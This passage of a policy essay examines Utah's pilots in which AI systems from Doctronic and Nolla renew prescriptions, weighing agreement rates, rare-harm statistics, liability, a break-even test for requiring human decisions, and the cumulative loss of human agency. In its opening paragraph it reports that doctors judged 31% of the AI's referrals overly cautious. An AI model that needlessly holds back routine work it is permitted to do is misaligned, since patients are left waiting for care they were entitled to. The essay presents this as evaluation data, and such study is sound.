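Nolla and the state don't appear to have published any results yet. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. Utah's first results come from an older pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a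 doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Overall, doctors and the AI agreed in about 85% of cases. The sample was small and came from the company, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live. The state has since tightened one condition. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately. This change is sensible, because safe renewals of blood-pressure pills are little evidence that the system can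 safely renew antidepressants.

Agreement with doctors is a questionable test for an AI that may be better than they are. Suppose an AI is right in 98% of yes-or-no cases, doctors are right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 88% of cases, so the AI would fail a test that requires 95% agreement. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other, so part of the disagreement was probably ordinary variation between doctors. The test can also be too easy, because a doctor who sees the AI's prescription before forming an opinion may approve a mistake, which would raise the agreement rate.

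The patient numbers are also too small to rule out rare harms. If 500 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which doctors have prescribed for decades. To show that serious events are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 patients with no such event. If a state copied Nolla's stages for a drug that can kill, it would loosen oversight far too early.

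Each prescription also goes out under a licensed doctor's name, even at the stages when no doctor sees it first. That doctor could take the blame for a system they barely control, as in the accidents Elish describes. Utah reduces this danger by making the company share responsibility. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. But the state can't waive federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

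### The break-even test

A mandate is worth its cost if the value of human authority per decision exceeds the welfare lost per decision. The loss is

accuracy lost × harm per wrong decision + cost of the professional's time

A hypothetical mandate that a doctor make the decision lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and uses $10 of the doctor's time per decision. If the doctor is choosing an acne cream and a wrong choice does $50 of harm, the loss is $2 + $10 = $12. If the doctor is reading a scan and a wrong reading shortens the patient's life by six months on average, valued at $75,000, the loss is $3,000 + $10 = $3,010. A patient who would pay $20 to have a doctor decide would be better off with the mandate for the cream, but not for the scan.

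People may care more about having a human decide when more is at stake. If someone values it at a fixed share of the harm a wrong decision would do, requiring a human decision is worthwhile only if that share exceeds 24% for the cream, or about 4% for the scan. The threshold is higher for the cream because the doctor's time makes up most of the cost there and almost none of it for the scan.

An average can also hide big differences between people. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 100 value a doctor's reading at $5,000 each and the rest don't care. The average value is $500, well below the cost of $3,010 per patient, so requiring a doctor to read every scan fails the test and loses about $2.5 million. Letting patients choose gains about $200,000, because only the 100 who want a doctor incur the cost. A mandate should therefore have to do better than other ways of protecting the same person's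 agency, as well as better than full automation. The value patients place on a doctor's reading counts only if the doctor actually makes the decision.

### Many small delegations

The test considers one type of decision at a time, so it can miss the cumulative loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose each delegation to an algorithm brings a benefit of 100, and the total loss of agency from n delegations is n². The first delegation adds only 1 to the loss. The fiftieth adds 99 (50² − 49²) and the fifty-first adds 101, so society should stop at 50. A regulator who assumes that every delegation causes as little loss as the first will approve them all. At 100 delegations, the total loss equals the total benefit, and any more would leave people worse off than if they had delegated nothing.

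If losses grow in this way, regulators should count what people have already delegated before approving anything more. They could also let each permission expire unless somebody renews it. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months and can be extended twice, by up to 12 months each time, though the state set that limit for experiments, not to protect human influence. Expiry dates help only if people can still do the work, so a hospital might have to pay some doctors to keep practising without AI, even where the AI is better.

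Nobody has measured how the loss grows, and a cap on the number of delegations would count delegating the choice of an acne cream the same as delegating the national budget. Limiting delegations that shift power, such as letting software set spending priorities or choose which officials to promote, would be better. The cumulative argument therefore gives little reason to require a radiologist's final say over mammograms.

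### Agency without an exchange rate

Some people reject the test because they think no amount of accuracy can compensate for lost agency. In its strictest form, this view would require a mandate for human decisions no matter how many people died from the extra mistakes, which few would accept for mammograms. It also can't settle conflicts between one person's agency and another's, such as a patient's and a radiologist's.

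The strict view is more plausible for a few decisions. If only a member of the community can condemn an offender, a more accurate forecast cannot replace a judge, and a judge should pass every prison sentence whatever the test shows. The judge could still use an algorithm's forecast of reoffending, with the legislature setting how much weight it gets. If two procedures respect the offender equally, the state has no reason to choose the one that leads to more crime or more needless imprisonment.

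A more moderate view is that agency and accuracy can't be ranked against each other. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Suppose a town can't say whether human decisions in its child-welfare office are better or worse than an algorithm that would protect ten more children a year. If the two options were equal in value, protecting an eleventh child would make the algorithm better. If the town still can't say which is better, the options weren't equal, and no exchange rate between agency and accuracy would describe its view.

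The town may be able to keep human decisions without setting a rate. An economist might say that keeping them implies they are worth at least eleven children's safety, but refusing an offer doesn't always reveal a price. A parent who won't sell a child for a million dollars, for example, hasn't valued the child at slightly more than a million. On this view, the town can use the break-even test to find out what it would give up under each option, but the residents or their representatives have to choose, and they should be able to revisit their choice when the algorithm improves.
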